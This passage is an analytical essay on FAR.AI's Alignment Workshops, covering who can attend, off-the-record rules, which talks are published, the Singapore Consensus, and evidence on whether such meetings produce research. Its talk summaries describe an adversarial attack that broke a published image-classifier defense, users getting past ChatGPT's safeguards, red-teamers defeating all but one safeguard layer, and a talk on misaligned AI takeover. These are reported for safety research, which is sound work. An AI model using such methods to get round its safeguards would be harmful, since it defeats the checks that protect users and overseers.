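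Partial support can leave out the most expensive item. One participant from the Philippines had a place at a safety summer school in Prague in July 2026. The school waived the fee and covered accommodation but could not pay for travel, so the participant asked for the money on Manifund, a site where people request funding for projects. A German foundation was already paying for a trip to Geneva just before, so the request covered only the journey from Geneva to Prague and part of the way home.

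Open conferences have the same difficulty. Anyone can register for FAccT, but not everyone can afford the trip. According to its *Registration fee waivers and travel grants*, the conference has been unable to support many deserving participants in the past because its budget is limited. People who attend the official socials at ICML and NeurIPS have to pay for a badge as well as the trip.

Visas are a particular problem for people who apply through FAR.AI's form. A traveler who needs a visa usually has to apply weeks ahead and explain the purpose of the trip, which is hard to do while waiting for a reply that may never come. Someone already going to ICML has a visa and a flight and can accept a late invitation to the workshop. Holding the workshop alongside ICML therefore helps machine learning researchers most and does little for a lawyer from Nairobi or Jakarta who has no other reason to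 make the trip.

Moving the workshop between cities spreads these difficulties but does not remove them. Holding it in Seoul made attending easier for researchers in Beijing but harder for those in Boston. Four of the eight workshops took place in the United States, and FAR.AI's *Events* page lists the next one for San Francisco on 24 and 25 April 2027. It will be the first Alignment Workshop there since 2023, and a good place to meet people from AI companies. Anyone who struggled to get a US visa for New Orleans or San Diego will have the same trouble again. Only online events avoid the problem entirely, but most people who registered for one of them, the Virtual AI Safety Unconference, never took part.

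### The figures that would settle it

FAR.AI could answer most of the question with records it probably already has. It receives the forms, sends the invitations and gives its guests an app that lists everyone attending. For each workshop, it could publish how many people applied, how many it invited, how many came and how many of those were attending their first Alignment Workshop. NeurIPS publishes similar totals for workshop proposals, and Horizon Omega published them for registrations and participation at its online unconference. Publishing totals would not break the off-the-record rule, because they would not name anyone.

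The share of first-time attendees is the most important of these numbers, and it would be more informative alongside the same share for applicants. Suppose 60% of the guests in Seoul were new. If 60% of applicants were also new, selection didn't change the share. If 90% were, FAR.AI favored people it already knew, even though most guests were new. Guests invited without an application form would need a separate line, because they didn't compete with the applicants.

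A first-time guest could already have spent ten years in safety research. FAR.AI asks applicants whether they currently do AI safety research, so it can distinguish these guests from newcomers to the field. Publishing the answers for the applicants it invited and those it didn't would show whether the form brings new people into the field.

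## What leaves the room

Researchers who aren't invited to a workshop can still benefit from it if they can watch the talks, check the claims and use the results. FAR.AI restricts what guests may report, but it has published more of what speakers said than "off the record" suggests.

### The press rules in Seoul

According to the event page for the 2026 workshop, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, conversations at the venue and messages on the event platform are off the record by default, with two exceptions. A participant can explicitly agree to let someone report a conversation, either on the record or "on background", which normally means without the speaker's name. Speakers in the main hall can also choose to put their remarks on the record, and the organizers then tell the audience.

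The Seoul rule was stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which many policy meetings use. Under the Chatham House Rule, guests may repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. In Seoul, they needed permission even to report it anonymously. The restrictions were about reporting, so a guest could presumably still go home and start work on an idea from a conversation.

FAR.AI admits journalists to its workshops. They may move around freely and talk to anyone, but they must wear a press badge, and they may record or take photos only if the session is on the record or all participants have agreed. Only registered press and the organizers may interview people for publication or write about the workshop for a news outlet. FAR.AI may remove anyone who breaks the rules and restrict their attendance at future events, which is a serious penalty for a researcher who relies on the workshops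 for contacts.

### Recordings since San Francisco

The organizers of the first workshop released recordings and transcripts of 26 talks by 25 people. According to *Alignment workshop talks*, the recordings include "the many questions, interjections and debates" from the audience. Viewers can therefore see which points other machine learning researchers challenged, for instance when Paul Christiano explained how misaligned AI could lead to a takeover.

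FAR.AI has kept publishing talks, and some of its later pages also have transcripts, such as the one for Gleave's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*. The discussion after a talk is harder to find. The transcript of Nicholas Carlini's talk in Vienna ends after one exchange, which the moderator introduces as "one of the questions".

| Workshop | Published | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
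| San Francisco, 2023 | 7 main talks and 19 lightning talks, with audience questions | No talk is known to be missing |
| New Orleans, 2023 | 35 sessions | The opening remarks, and at least one other talk |
| Vienna, 2024 | Recordings of the workshop | The next day's unconference |
| Seoul, 2026 | Recorded talks and a long written account | Whether two of the advertised speakers gave talks |

Tan counted a keynote, 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks in New Orleans, three more than the 35 sessions on *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*. The opening remarks by Richard Ngo and Tim Lillicrap may account for two of the three. Lillicrap spoke about his personal experiences and his sense of urgency, which a speaker might reasonably prefer to keep off the internet.

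The Seoul event page lists Owain Evans and Zhijing Jin as speakers, but FAR.AI's account of the day, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, mentions neither. They may have spoken off the record or dropped out, or FAR.AI may not have had space to include them. Without a list of withheld sessions, outsiders can't tell whether a missing talk was confidential or cancelled.

FAR.AI posted recordings within about seven weeks of the Vienna workshop and three weeks of the Seoul one, so guests had only a short head start on the published talks. Their advantage lasts longer for what they heard in office hours, small groups and one-to-one meetings, which these collections leave out. Kyung Eun Lim, the newcomer in London, got the most useful advice on her project from conversations like these.

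### Carlini's warning in Vienna

*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024) starts with an adversarial example made from a photo of a cat. An image classifier labels the original a cat with 88% confidence and the altered version guacamole with 99% confidence. An attacker finds the alterations by gradient descent, the same method that trains the classifier. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors, while the attack adjusts the image to increase them.

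Anyone who can train such a model can therefore test a defense automatically. Ordinary software has no equivalent, so people have to look for its bugs one by one. Carlini said that even with this advantage, and after more than 9,000 papers, the best defenses had hardly improved since 2020.

He then showed a recording of himself breaking a defense that had appeared at a leading computer security conference that year. The classifier labeled 92% of ordinary test images correctly. When he ran the attack from the defense's own paper on some of them, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that improves a classifier is probably altering the images in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

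Carlini thought that alignment researchers had a harder problem. They might want a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 when the model does so and 0 when it doesn't. Text is also made of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly like an image. When Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend, Carlini said it might, but that testing the defense would be harder. He could judge an image defense in two days, but doubted anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. He advised the audience to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

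The transcript preserves the whole argument but not the slides, the graph or the code. It also doesn't identify the broken defense, so a reader who wants to check the demonstration has to work out which one it was. It was probably Sabre. An online bibliography, the *‘adversarial examples (AI)’ directory*, lists a 2024 paper by Carlini about breaking Sabre by fixing one line of code.

Most of what Carlini told the Vienna guests was already public. He had given a talk called *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022), and a year later he asked in *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, 2023) whether adversarial techniques could test alignment. He told the guests that they were not his usual audience. They got advice from a neighboring field and a chance to question him, rather than early access to a result.

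### Rabanser's argument in Seoul

Stephan Rabanser of Princeton spoke on the opening panel in Seoul about why AI agents that score well on benchmarks still fail in ordinary use. He argued that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing never certify a system by a single accuracy figure, and he proposed judging agents on four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In his measurements, accuracy had risen steadily across recent models while reliability had stayed nearly flat.

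The panel gave its audience a summary of an argument that had been public since February in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports tests of 15 models on two benchmarks and was in the proceedings of ICML, which was meeting in the same city that week.

The paper includes definitions that a panel has no time to explain. To measure how consistent an agent's results are, the researchers run each task several times, calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.64 if 90% succeed, and 0 if half succeed. An agent can therefore be perfectly consistent while failing every task, which is why they measure reliability separately from accuracy. For robustness to wording, they divide accuracy on rephrased instructions by accuracy on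 the originals, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

FAR.AI's account doesn't mention that the flat line leaves out safety. The line shows Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They exclude safety because an average would hide rare disasters, such as a catastrophe caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They also use "safety" narrowly, for the damage an agent does by accident, and they don't test deliberate attacks. Someone who had only heard about the panel could easily think the line covered all four dimensions.

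The panel added something that the paper could not. Gleave, who was also on it, said that FAR.AI's testers now rarely break through all the safeguards of a leading proprietary model. Instead, they find that every layer except one fails, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system. This is useful information from people who do the testing, but FAR.AI's account includes no data or model names, so outsiders who learn of the claim cannot check it.

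FAR.AI says in *Past Events* that its events share "early-stage results". Neither Carlini's nor Rabanser's talk fits that description well, though two talks are a small sample. Jesse Hoogland's launch of Resolution, a new alignment organization, was closer to news.

### The Singapore Consensus

Some closed meetings produce a joint text. More than 100 people from 11 countries met at the Singapore Conference on AI on 26 April 2025, during ICLR and three days after the workshop described in FAR.AI's *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes. The published list of names doesn't show how the organizers chose the participants.

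The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tsinghua's Lan Xue, wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas. They sent it to all the participants and revised it several times after comments in writing and in person. It recommends research in three areas:

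- Risk assessment, including better tests of dangerous abilities, measurements that other people can repeat, and secure ways for outside auditors to examine a model.
- Development, which means specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and verifying the result.
- Control, or monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary. This area also covers preparing society for the effects of AI.

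The text leaves out policy research. It argues that companies and countries can share some safety work even though they compete, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information.

A document like this makes a closed meeting easier to judge because outsiders can see who took part, follow the citations, dispute particular claims and compare editions. After a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, the organizers published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They made societal resilience a separate fourth area because incidents of misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. The new edition also cites Rabanser and colleagues on the gap between benchmark scores and real-world reliability, so their finding was reaching policymakers through the open paper as well.

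But the word "consensus" can overstate the agreement. The first edition lists contributors in their individual capacities and does not distinguish those who supported every recommendation from those who objected to some. The summary of the second reports "a high level of expert agreement" but gives no figure. Agreement is also easier when a list is long. Most people in technical AI safety could find their own subject somewhere in the three areas, and nobody had to say which subject should get less money.

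The text is also not independent of the Alignment Workshops. Stephen Casper, their most frequent speaker, helped coordinate the writing of the first edition and was a lead writer of the second. Gleave contributed to both editions.

### A position paper from Berkeley

According to FAR.AI's event page, *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, the Berkeley meeting of 19 April 2024 brought together leading scientists who had "independently converged" on the idea of giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that followed in May, describes three components of this approach. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it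 does.

The paper's 17 authors argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A guarantee could cover situations nobody has tested, but only if the world model describes them correctly. They also accept that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally.

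Carlini raised a similar difficulty in Vienna three months later, when he asked for a formula that detects bomb instructions. Outsiders can compare the two arguments because both are public. Critics have also publicly debated how far formal proofs can help with AI safety, and their objections would have been harder to make against an unrecorded discussion.

The paper is good evidence of what its authors believe but weak evidence of what the field believes, because the organizers invited people who already shared the approach. Some of its ideas also predate the meeting. The paper cites similar proposals going back to 2020, and Bengio and Max Tegmark had given talks on the subject in New Orleans four months before Berkeley. The workshop seems to have helped people with related ideas agree on a common name and framework. FAR.AI's page lists no sessions, so the public can't see what the participants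 disagreed about.

### Candor and its cost

Confidentiality is most useful for unfinished work. A researcher can show a puzzling result and ask what might be wrong with it, without a recording of the mistake still circulating years later. Company employees may also be able to mention that a method failed, even if their employer would never approve a blog post about it. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because guests may not repeat the remarks that would prove it.

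The public talks in Seoul suggest that people can be fairly frank on the record. Jiayu Shen of Alibaba admitted that checking a model against the company's entire specification of good behavior was still unsolved. Lisa Soder of the European AI Office warned against identical rules everywhere. She joined the panel on global perspectives in a personal capacity, which gave her some of the freedom that secrecy would have.

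Carlini's demonstration is the best argument on the other side. He could break the defense because its paper and code were public. If it had been presented off the record, the audience might have believed that it worked, and the person most likely to find the error might not have been in the room. Secrecy about failures also wastes time, because a doctoral student elsewhere may spend months trying a method that the guests already know doesn't work.

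On balance, confidentiality is easy to defend for private conversations and results that may still change, but harder for prepared talks in front of 200 people, especially when the speakers have already published the papers.

### A better public record

FAR.AI could keep conversations private and still publish more about the rest of the day. It could record talks in the main hall unless the speaker objects, and list every session, including the withheld ones. Each recording could come with slides, links to any papers and anonymized audience questions. A speaker with unfinished results could ask to delay publication for six months, or until the paper is out.

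Small discussion groups could appoint someone to write up the main points without attributing them. The 2018 Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning, which Ian Goodfellow co-organized, produced notes of this kind, and they still show what worried the participants.

Joint texts should record disagreement. The organizers of the next Singapore meeting could ask participants to vote anonymously on each recommendation, then publish the totals with a few lines from anyone who dissents. If 95 out of 100 people supported secure access for outside auditors and only 55 supported more work on formal verification, a funder would learn much more from those totals than from a statement that experts broadly agreed on both.

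## What the events produce for their cost

An event is worth its cost only if it leads to research or collaboration that would not have happened without it. Recordings and joint texts show what people said and agreed at these events, but not whether the events made a difference. Stephan Rabanser's paper, for example, was public five months before he summarized it in Seoul, and two guests who start a project together might have met at the conference anyway.

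In 2023, the Center for AI Safety commissioned the most detailed public estimate, a cost-effectiveness model of its own programs. It covers the safety social at NeurIPS 2022, an official NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety, and a prize contest. The Center had a stake in the result, since it paid for the workshop's prizes and counts these programs as part of its portfolio.

### A unit for research time

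*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of research, meaning 50 weeks of 40 hours, under six conditions:

- a research scientist does the work;
- the scientist has average ability for machine learning;
- the topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness;
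- the scientist is at peak productivity;
- the work happens now, not years later;
- the scientist stays in AI.

Other work counts for more or less than this. The formula for one participant is

*s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *v*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to 60 years,

where *s* is the weight for the type of researcher and *a* is ability. Inside the integral, *h* is time spent on research, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity, *v* the discount for later work and *q* the chance of still being in AI. The modelers calculate this with and without the event, and the difference is the event's benefit.

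In a hypothetical example, an event costs $100,000 and has 100 participants, each with a 1% chance of moving from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness and staying there for 60 years. That gives 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per person and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

The Center's actual estimates used large weights. A professor counted as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. The Center expected students to be worth 0.67 of a scientist after graduating, because some would become professors. It rated research on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. It assumed everyone at these events had average ability, reasoning that open events don't select people.

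In the model, research also loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. The modelers argue that young fields often grow exponentially, so early researchers have more influence on their direction. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about five years done today. The modelers acknowledge that others might prefer later research because more advanced AI models will be available to study.

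### From an evening's guests to 150 research years

The modelers add these adjustments one at a time. The table shows the estimated benefit in QARYs after each step.

| Step | Social | Official workshop |
|---|---|---|
| All participants count equally, and each has a 1% chance of switching to adversarial robustness | 180 | 340 |
| Weights for professors, scientists, engineers and students | 400 | 710 |
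| Assumed changes in research topics replace the 1% chance | 2,100 | 5,200 |
| Productivity, people leaving AI, and the 20% discount | 150 | 360 |

The social cost about $5,200, so its 150 QARYs come to roughly 29,000 per $1 million. The workshop cost $110,000, so its 360 QARYs come to about 3,300 per $1 million.

A reader who examined the code found that, in the model, the social had about 312 attendees on average and raised the average relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.2574, an increase of 0.0514. With the model's weights, each attendee counts as 2.2 scientists on average (400 divided by 180), and the last step reduces 60 years to about 4.3. Multiplying 312 by 2.2, 0.0514 and 4.3 gives about 150, which matches the model's result.

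The average can only be 2.2 if at least 13% of the attendees were professors. Without professors, it would be at most 1, and the estimate would fall by more than half.

The difference in cost comes mostly from the workshop's prizes, not from running an evening or a day of talks. About $100,000 of its budget went to prizes, including awards for papers with an appendix on existential risk. The modelers estimate that with $75,000 less prize money, the same workshop would have produced 250 QARYs for $35,000, or about 7,000 per $1 million. By that estimate, the extra $75,000 bought 110 QARYs, or only about 1,500 per $1 million.

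A donor also could not expect 29,000 QARYs from spending $1 million on socials, because that would pay for more than 190 socials and NeurIPS does not have enough interested researchers to fill them. The modelers say that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes.

### How much depends on the assumed effect

If the assumed effect on each participant is too high, the estimated benefit is too high by the same proportion.

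| Assumed effect per participant | Social, QARYs per $1 million | Official workshop, QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 29,000 | 3,300 |
| Halved | 14,000 | 1,600 |
| Cut tenfold | 2,900 | 330 |

If the modelers overestimated both effects equally, the social stays ahead by about nine to one. The workshop comes out ahead only if their estimate of the social's effect is more than about 8.8 times too high relative to their estimate of the workshop's.

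The modelers also compare the events with paying people to do research. They estimate that funding a research scientist to work on trojans for a year costs $500,000 and produces 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. Funding a doctoral student to work on the same subject for five years costs $250,000 and produces 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per $1 million. Both events produce more QARYs per dollar than either, even after a tenfold cut to their estimated output, although the scientist in the comparison has ten times the average ability.

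A reader commenting on the companion post, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, could not find that tenfold ability multiplier in the code, where the ability settings all seemed to equal one. But the published figure must include it at least for the scientist working on trojans, because a year of average work on a topic with a relevance of ten would produce no more than 10 QARYs.

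### Where the numbers came from

The modelers estimated the effect on participants without measuring it. They asked people with experience of the events what participants would probably work on before and after, and the Center rated how relevant each topic was. Staff then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. The modelers say that most assumptions followed "a short moment of thought". In a footnote they call the method unsuitable for such an important number, and recommend comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

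They also defined attendance at the social generously, roughly estimating how many people stayed for more than five minutes. Workshop attendees counted only if they sat through at least one complete presentation.

The reader who examined the code was surprised that a social could produce about half a QARY per attendee, and asked whether the modelers knew of an especially valuable collaboration that began there. The reader also noticed that the code divided one total by 400 people although average attendance was about 312, and suspected one of the numbers was wrong.

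Another reader asked how the modelers had estimated how many people changed their research. The modelers described the process above, agreed it was far from perfect, and said they would rather survey participants before and after an event. But they argued that the ranking of the programs did not depend heavily on these guesses, because the assumed effects differed by a factor of only about 2, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the average researcher weight by about 7.

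The reader objected that one format might change far more people's research than the other, and that seems right. A factor of 2 would not reverse the order of the social and the workshop, but that factor is the ratio of two guesses, and no data rule out a factor of 9.

The assumed average increase of 0.05 is more modest than it sounds, though. It would result if one attendee in 200 moved permanently from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of ten, which is one or two people among 312. One or two people at a large social could plausibly have taken up safety research later, but it is less plausible that they did so because of the social, since the organizers had advertised it to people who were already interested in the subject or working on it.

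The estimate is also dated. With a 20% annual discount, research in 2026 is worth about half as much as research in 2023, and the field has grown a lot since then. By the modelers' reasoning, someone who joins the field now has less influence than someone who joined at the time of the social.

### The New Orleans grant

No comparable model exists for the Alignment Workshops, but one of their grants is public. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists a $166,500 grant to FAR.AI to support a two-day workshop before NeurIPS 2023. If the grant covered the whole cost, the workshop cost about $1,100 for each of its 149 participants, compared with about $15 per person for the 2022 social and $200 for the official workshop.

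The grant notice gives no total budget. FAR.AI may have had other income for the workshop, in which case the cost was higher. If the grant also helped pay for the much larger evening social, the cost per person reached was lower. None of these figures includes flights, hotels or the guests' time, which at two days each for 149 people comes to 298 days, or about 1.2 working years of research.

The Center's model gives a rough idea of how much the New Orleans workshop would have had to achieve for $166,500:

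| To be as cost-effective as | QARYs needed in total | QARYs needed per guest |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a scientist to work on trojans | 28 | 0.2 |
| The official workshop | 545 | 3.7 |
| The 2022 social | 4,800 | 32 |

An invited workshop has an advantage in this model because its hosts can choose professors. A professor whose research shifted as much as the average attendee's at the social would be worth about 2.2 QARYs. Even a room of only professors would produce about 330 QARYs, enough to beat paying a scientist but not to match the official workshop. Two days might change people's research more than an evening does, but they would have to change each professor's research about 15 times as much to match the social.

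These calculations leave out coordination, which FAR.AI now also wants from its workshops. A QARY measures only research, so the total would not include the benefit of an official writing better safety rules after meeting researchers in London.

A simpler comparison, which doesn't need the weights, is with a doctoral student's pay. At $50,000 a year, the grant would have paid a student for a little over three years. If the workshop led three or four guests to spend an extra year on useful safety research, it was probably good value for the funder. That is a small share of the 149 guests, but nobody has published evidence that it happened.

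### Testimonials and surveys

FAR.AI's events page includes praise from guests but no survey results. Besides Anca Dragan and Brad Knox, it quotes Yoshua Bengio, who credits FAR.AI's events with supporting coordinated global action on safety research. He is well placed to judge the field, but he also gave the keynote in San Diego.

Testimonials would be weak evidence even from people with no connection to the workshop. The host chooses which ones to print, so readers can't tell how many guests were disappointed. Guests can say they enjoyed the event or met someone interesting, but they can't know what they would have done if they had stayed home. A productive day of conversation also may not lead to any research.

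The surveys from the Melbourne and online unconferences are better, because the organizers published unfavorable answers too. But few participants answered, and they did so before new contacts had time to write a paper together. FAR.AI could ask its guests a year after an event to name new collaborators and joint papers, which outsiders could check. The answers would show, for example, whether Kyung Eun Lim's possible collaboration went ahead, but not how many of these projects would have started anyway.

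### Ninety minutes at Harvard

Researchers in other sciences have found ways to answer that question. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, used a Harvard grant program for medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening meetings in early 2012, and 402 people took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to 12 rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

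Applications were due about five weeks later and needed at least two investigators. Of the pairs who had been in the same room, 0.28% applied together, compared with 0.16% of pairs from different rooms, an increase of 75%. Everyone had received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so the difference came from meeting in person. This supports workshops over recordings, at least for finding collaborators.

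The result is uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from almost no increase to more than a doubling. The effect is also small in absolute terms, since an extra 0.12 percentage points means one additional joint application for about every 830 pairs, or around eight across all 12 rooms. The same increase among the roughly 11,000 possible pairs in New Orleans would produce about 13 new collaborations, at a cost of about $13,000 each.

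That calculation could be too high or too low. Unlike the guests in New Orleans, the Harvard researchers worked near one another and could apply within weeks for a share of $800,000, but the New Orleans guests had two days together. A joint application also shows only an intention to do research.

### Smaller groups, larger effects

Group size may matter more than meeting length. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied Scialog conferences, where about 50 invited early-career scientists spend three days in assigned discussion groups and then form teams to write proposals. These conferences are closer to an Alignment Workshop than the Harvard evenings were. Among pairs who did not already know each other, sharing a session of three or four people raised the odds of writing a proposal together almost ninefold, from 0.017 to 0.15.

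The organizers assigned these groups with an algorithm that mixed disciplines and research methods, and many possible schedules would have done this about equally well. Zajdela and colleagues compared the real schedule of one conference with 2,500 alternatives that the organizers could have chosen. Pairs who ended up collaborating had spent more time together than they would have under more than 99% of the alternatives. This suggests that the meetings caused the collaborations, though less conclusively than random assignment would.

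The conference was designed to produce teams, and proposals were due before attendees left, so the effect on later research may be much smaller. More time together made no significant difference to whether a proposal won funding. Still, the study suggests a cheap improvement for FAR.AI, which already schedules breakout discussions. It could use them to put guests who don't know each other into groups of four, instead of relying on an app and coffee breaks.

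### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

Both studies measure only proposals. The best evidence on published papers comes from Hurricane Isaac, which forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. The people who missed the meeting later wrote fewer papers together, and their plans and ambitions can't explain this because they had not chosen to stay away.

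In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin studied the effect of a conference's cancellation, using data on 17,468 academics and 86 million pairs of conference participants. Their difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how two groups change over the same period, found that the cancellation reduced an academic's likelihood of writing an article with another attendee by 18%. They also found signs that conferences match co-authors better, since the resulting papers appear in higher-ranked journals.

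Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the academics due to attend published 548 joint papers instead of the expected 624, a loss of 76, or about 12%. This is lower than the 18% because it measures the number of papers rather than each person's likelihood of writing one.

This study is better evidence for the value of NeurIPS than for the value of the events beside it, because the political scientists lost an entire conference. Without an Alignment Workshop, most of its guests would still have spent the week in the same city, so the workshop probably contributes less than a meeting held on its own. It may still contribute something, since two particular people can easily miss each other in a crowd of 20,000.

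Meetings seem to overcome distance more easily than differences of subject, so they may not do much to widen a field. At Harvard, the effect was strongest for researchers in the same clinical area. In political science, the cancellation did the most harm to collaborations between researchers at distant institutions who worked on closely related topics. *Engineering serendipity*, another study of pairs of scientists, found that joint grant applicants were more likely to later publish together if they came from the same field. A workshop in Seoul might connect alignment researchers from Beijing and Boston without producing much work between alignment researchers and lawyers.

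### Drawing lots for the last places

FAR.AI could measure the effect of its workshops without inviting anyone it considers unsuitable. It could first invite the speakers and the guests it most wants, and reject applicants who clearly don't fit. If that left 100 borderline applicants for 50 places, the organizers would have no strong reason to prefer one over another, so they could draw lots.

Two years later, someone outside FAR.AI could compare the two groups. The main outcomes might be whether each person had published safety research, taken a job in the field or written a paper with someone from the guest list. Much of this would be easy to find out, because the application form already asks for a Google Scholar link. FAR.AI should publish the chosen outcomes before the draw, so that nobody can pick the most flattering ones later. The comparison should keep everyone in the group they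 were drawn into, even winners who never came, because people who turn up may be keener than those who don't.

A lottery at one workshop could detect only a large effect. If 20% of the losers and 40% of the winners later published safety research, 50 people in each group would give a slightly better than even chance of a statistically significant result. If the rates were 20% and 30%, FAR.AI would need to combine about four workshops for similar odds. No feasible lottery could detect a change as small as the one the Center's modelers assumed for the social, where one or two of the 312 people would account for the entire benefit.

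Some people who lose the lottery would watch the recordings or meet the guests at the conference anyway, which would make the workshop look less effective than it is. The lottery also would not measure the workshop's effect on senior skeptics, whom FAR.AI probably invites directly. To measure that, FAR.AI could list 60 skeptical professors, invite a random 30 this year and the rest next year, and compare the two groups' work in the months between.

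Researchers have tested scientific meetings this way before. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* evaluated two five-day Innovation Labs, in 2017 and 2018, where early-career scholars from different disciplines formed teams and developed research proposals. If FAR.AI doesn't want to leave admission to chance, it could copy the Harvard experiment and randomize only the breakout groups. It could still admit everyone it wanted, and the randomization would add very little expense.
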